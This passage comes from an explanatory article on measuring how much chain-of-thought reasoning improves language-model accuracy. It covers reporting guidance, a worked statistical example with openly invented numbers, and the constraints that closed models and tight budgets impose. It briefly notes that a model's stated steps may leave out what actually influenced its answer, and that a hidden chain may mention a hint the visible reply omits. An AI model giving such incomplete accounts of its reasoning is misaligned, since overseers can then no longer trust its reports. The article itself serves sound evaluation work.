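The official advice covers settings well. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report the reasoning effort next to the result and to record the model version, the provider and the version of the test code. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same open model with different context lengths or numerical precision, giving it different abilities. The guide also notes that replies can vary even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness.

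American guidance is less settled. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), with comments open until March 31. Its three parts cover objectives, running the tests, and analysis and reporting. The NAAIMES guide builds on that draft. In early December 2026, the news list of NIST's AI centre still showed no final version.

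The omissions are understandable because the guidance concerns capability scores in general, and a score of 80% needs no direct-answer baseline. But an evaluator who claims that reasoning added 10 points could follow all of this advice and still leave out the baseline readers need to interpret that claim.

In practice, evaluators disclose less than even the general advice calls for. Leaderboards, company blogs and developers' model reports use incompatible formats and often omit details that readers need. Google's 2023 report on Gemini did better because it gave figures for a fair comparison as well as for the headline comparison. Academic studies don't set a good example for direct answers either, since most of the comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined left those answers unconstrained.

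To limit contamination, ISED proposes keeping part of every test set private. The evaluator can then compare a model's scores on the public and private questions. The department says how much to withhold is an open question, but warns that only withholding a large proportion will reduce the risk substantially, because developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training.

### A worked example

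All the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator gives a model 1,000 questions that played no part in choosing the prompt:

- With chain of thought, it gets 80% right.
- When asked for the answer alone, it gets 70% right, and 60% of its replies are long, so w is 0.6.
- When forced to answer directly, it gets 45% right.
- On altered versions of the questions, it gets 74% right with chain of thought.
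- Graders find valid steps behind 90% of its right answers.

The gain is 80 − 70 = 10 points over the requested baseline and 80 − 45 = 35 points over the forced one. The corrected gain, which estimates the smaller figure from the larger one, is

(1 − 0.6) × 35 = 14 points.

The model's unrequested working can account for 21 of the 25 points between the two gains, but the other 4 need another explanation. If long requested answers are right 80% of the time, short ones must be right 55% of the time, 10 points more than forced answers, to give 70% overall. Perhaps the model gave short answers mainly to easy questions, or the forced opening lowered its accuracy.

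To find the uncertainty of the 35-point gain, the evaluator compares the two runs question by question. The model gets 410 questions right both ways, 390 only with chain of thought, 40 only when forced, and 160 neither way. Let b be 390, c be 40 and n be 1,000. The standard error, which measures how much the gain would typically vary from one set of similar questions to another, is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(430 − 122.5) / 1,000 ≈ 0.018,

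or about 1.8 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 31.6 to 38.4 points.

Treating the runs as if they used different questions would give a standard error of 2.0 points, so pairing makes little difference here. It matters more when the two runs mostly agree. If the model gets 130 questions right only with chain of thought and 30 only when asked for the answer alone, the standard error of the 10-point gain is 1.2 points with pairing and 1.9 without.

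Pairing can also detect a difference that isn't clear from separate intervals. On 1,000 questions, scores of 80% and 77% have overlapping intervals. But if one model alone solves 40 questions and the other alone solves 10, the 3-point difference has a standard error of only 0.7 points and is very unlikely to be chance. Readers who have only the two totals can't make this comparison, and for them ISED's advice about overlapping intervals is sound. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. There may be no statistical reason to think a model with 87 right is better, because the two intervals overlap.

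The formula assumes the questions are independent, so ten altered versions of one problem shouldn't count as ten questions. It also doesn't cover the effect of rewording the prompt, which the evaluator has to measure by trying several prompts. More elaborate statistical models can also estimate question difficulty. NIST tried this approach on 22 leading language models with three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and BIG-Bench Hard, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

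On the altered questions, accuracy is 6 points lower, with a margin of error just under 4 points if the evaluator treats the two sets as separate. Some of the original score may therefore come from memorised answers, unless the altered questions are harder. The drop doesn't show that the gain over the forced baseline shrank. If forced accuracy fell from 45% to 37% on the altered questions, that gain would rise from 35 points to 37.

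Accuracy with valid steps is 0.8 × 90% = 72%, but this figure depends heavily on the grader. Suppose the grader is a model that catches 73% of flawed solutions and wrongly flags 4% of sound ones, the rates that Yeadon and colleagues measured for Fable 5. Since it flagged 10% of the right answers, the true share with a bad step would be

(10 − 4) / (73 − 4) ≈ 8.7%,

and accuracy with valid steps would be about 73%. If it caught only 40% of the bad steps behind right answers, the same 10% would imply a true share of about 17% and an accuracy of 67%.

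The evaluator could fairly make these claims:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| 80% | With this prompt and these settings, the model answers about four in five similar questions correctly. |
| 10 points | Prompting for steps beats asking for the answer alone, in these exact words, by about 10 points. |
| 35 points | Replies with room for steps beat forced answers by about 35 points, some of which may come from the forced opening. |
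| 14 points | Unrequested working can explain most of the difference between the two gains. |
| 74% | Most of the accuracy carries over to altered questions of the same kind. |
| 72% | On about 72% of questions, the answer was right and the graders accepted the steps. |

None of these results shows that the steps reflect how the model reached its answers. Testing that would require the evaluator to plant hints or change the steps.

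### When the model is closed

For several leading models, an outside evaluator can't run the whole programme. If evaluators can't turn off a model's reasoning, they can use the lowest setting, ask for the answer alone, and record how many reasoning tokens the provider reports. They should then call the result the gain from a higher reasoning setting. A 3-point gain could mean that the written steps hardly matter, or that the model did nearly all the useful reasoning at the lowest setting.

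If an evaluator scores only the replies with no reported reasoning tokens, the result may overstate how well the model answers directly, because a model that can skip reasoning may do so on the easy questions. The evaluator can report the number of these replies and their accuracy, but not as the direct-answer score for the whole test.

When the reasoning is hidden, the length of the visible reply is also a poor guide to w. A one-word answer may follow thousands of unseen tokens, so the evaluator should count those too. If nearly every reply then counts as long, w is close to 1 and the requested baseline is effectively a chain-of-thought run.

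An evaluator can't run a forced baseline unless the provider lets users begin the model's reply. Ariel and colleagues could run theirs on Qwen4-Max and two other large models only because the providers they used allowed this. When a provider doesn't, it is better to report that no forced baseline was available than to substitute a strict token limit.

Hidden chains limit tests of the steps even more. An evaluator can grade the solution that the model shows to users and label it as the shown solution. Grading a summary of the chain is riskier, because the summary may omit or correct a bad step. Outsiders can still plant hints and see whether the answer changes, but the hidden chain may mention a hint that the reply doesn't, as often happened in Young's tests.

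Changing the steps requires access that only the developer has. Developers could run these experiments themselves, or let a government institute run them on the raw chains. ISED already suggests something similar for sensitive results, with some details shared only with trusted bodies and others only with the developer. Testers should disclose any ties to the developer. Results from open-weight models are no substitute, because models differ too much in how often their stated reasoning includes what influenced their answers.

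### When money is short

NAAIMES leaves open which tests an evaluator with little money should prioritise. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute INESIA, a member of the network, advises evaluators to work out which decision the results will inform and what result would change it. They should then start with light tests, go deeper only if those find something, and state the limits of what they did.

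For a company that only wants right answers, this suggests an order for making cuts:

- Drop the tests of whether the steps explain the answer, since no result would change the decision.
- Grade a sample of solutions instead of all of them. With 200 right answers, a 90% share with valid steps has a margin of error of about four points.
- Drop the direct-answer baselines, unless the company might turn the steps off to save money.
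- Keep a small set of altered or new questions, because contamination can mislead even someone who cares only about accuracy.
- Keep the main run, a record of its settings and some time to read the replies.

Cost alone is seldom a good reason to drop the forced baseline. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each chain-of-thought answer takes 500 tokens, and that the requested run gives 600 long answers of 400 tokens and 400 short ones of 10. For 1,000 questions, the chain-of-thought run would produce 500,000 tokens, the requested run 244,000, and the forced run, capped at 16 tokens per answer, at most 16,000. Having experts grade the reasoning steps is likely to cost far more than any of these runs.

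Large effects can also be detected with fewer questions. Using 250 questions instead of 1,000 doubles the standard errors. In the worked example, the margin of error would then be about 7 points for the 35-point gain and about 5 points for the 10-point gain, so both gains would still be clear.

For the same money, new questions usually give a more precise score than repeated attempts. Suppose accuracy is 80%, and half the variance in results comes from differences between questions and half from chance in the replies. Asking 1,000 questions once each gives a standard error of 1.3 points, while asking 200 questions five times each gives 2.2. Repeats are worth paying for when the claim is about consistency, as in the Wharton tests.

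NAAIMES recommends running a few questions first, reading the transcripts and fixing what is broken before paying for the rest. An evaluator who reads a few dozen replies would notice if a model leaves out the answer box or runs out of tokens before it answers.

Which tests to cut first depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. A hospital that plans to show doctors the model's steps as reasons for a diagnosis needs faithfulness tests and step grading more than it needs to measure the gain from chain-of-thought. A government institute testing for dangerous capabilities should spend most of its budget on finding the strongest prompts and settings, because with weaker ones it could miss a dangerous capability altogether.
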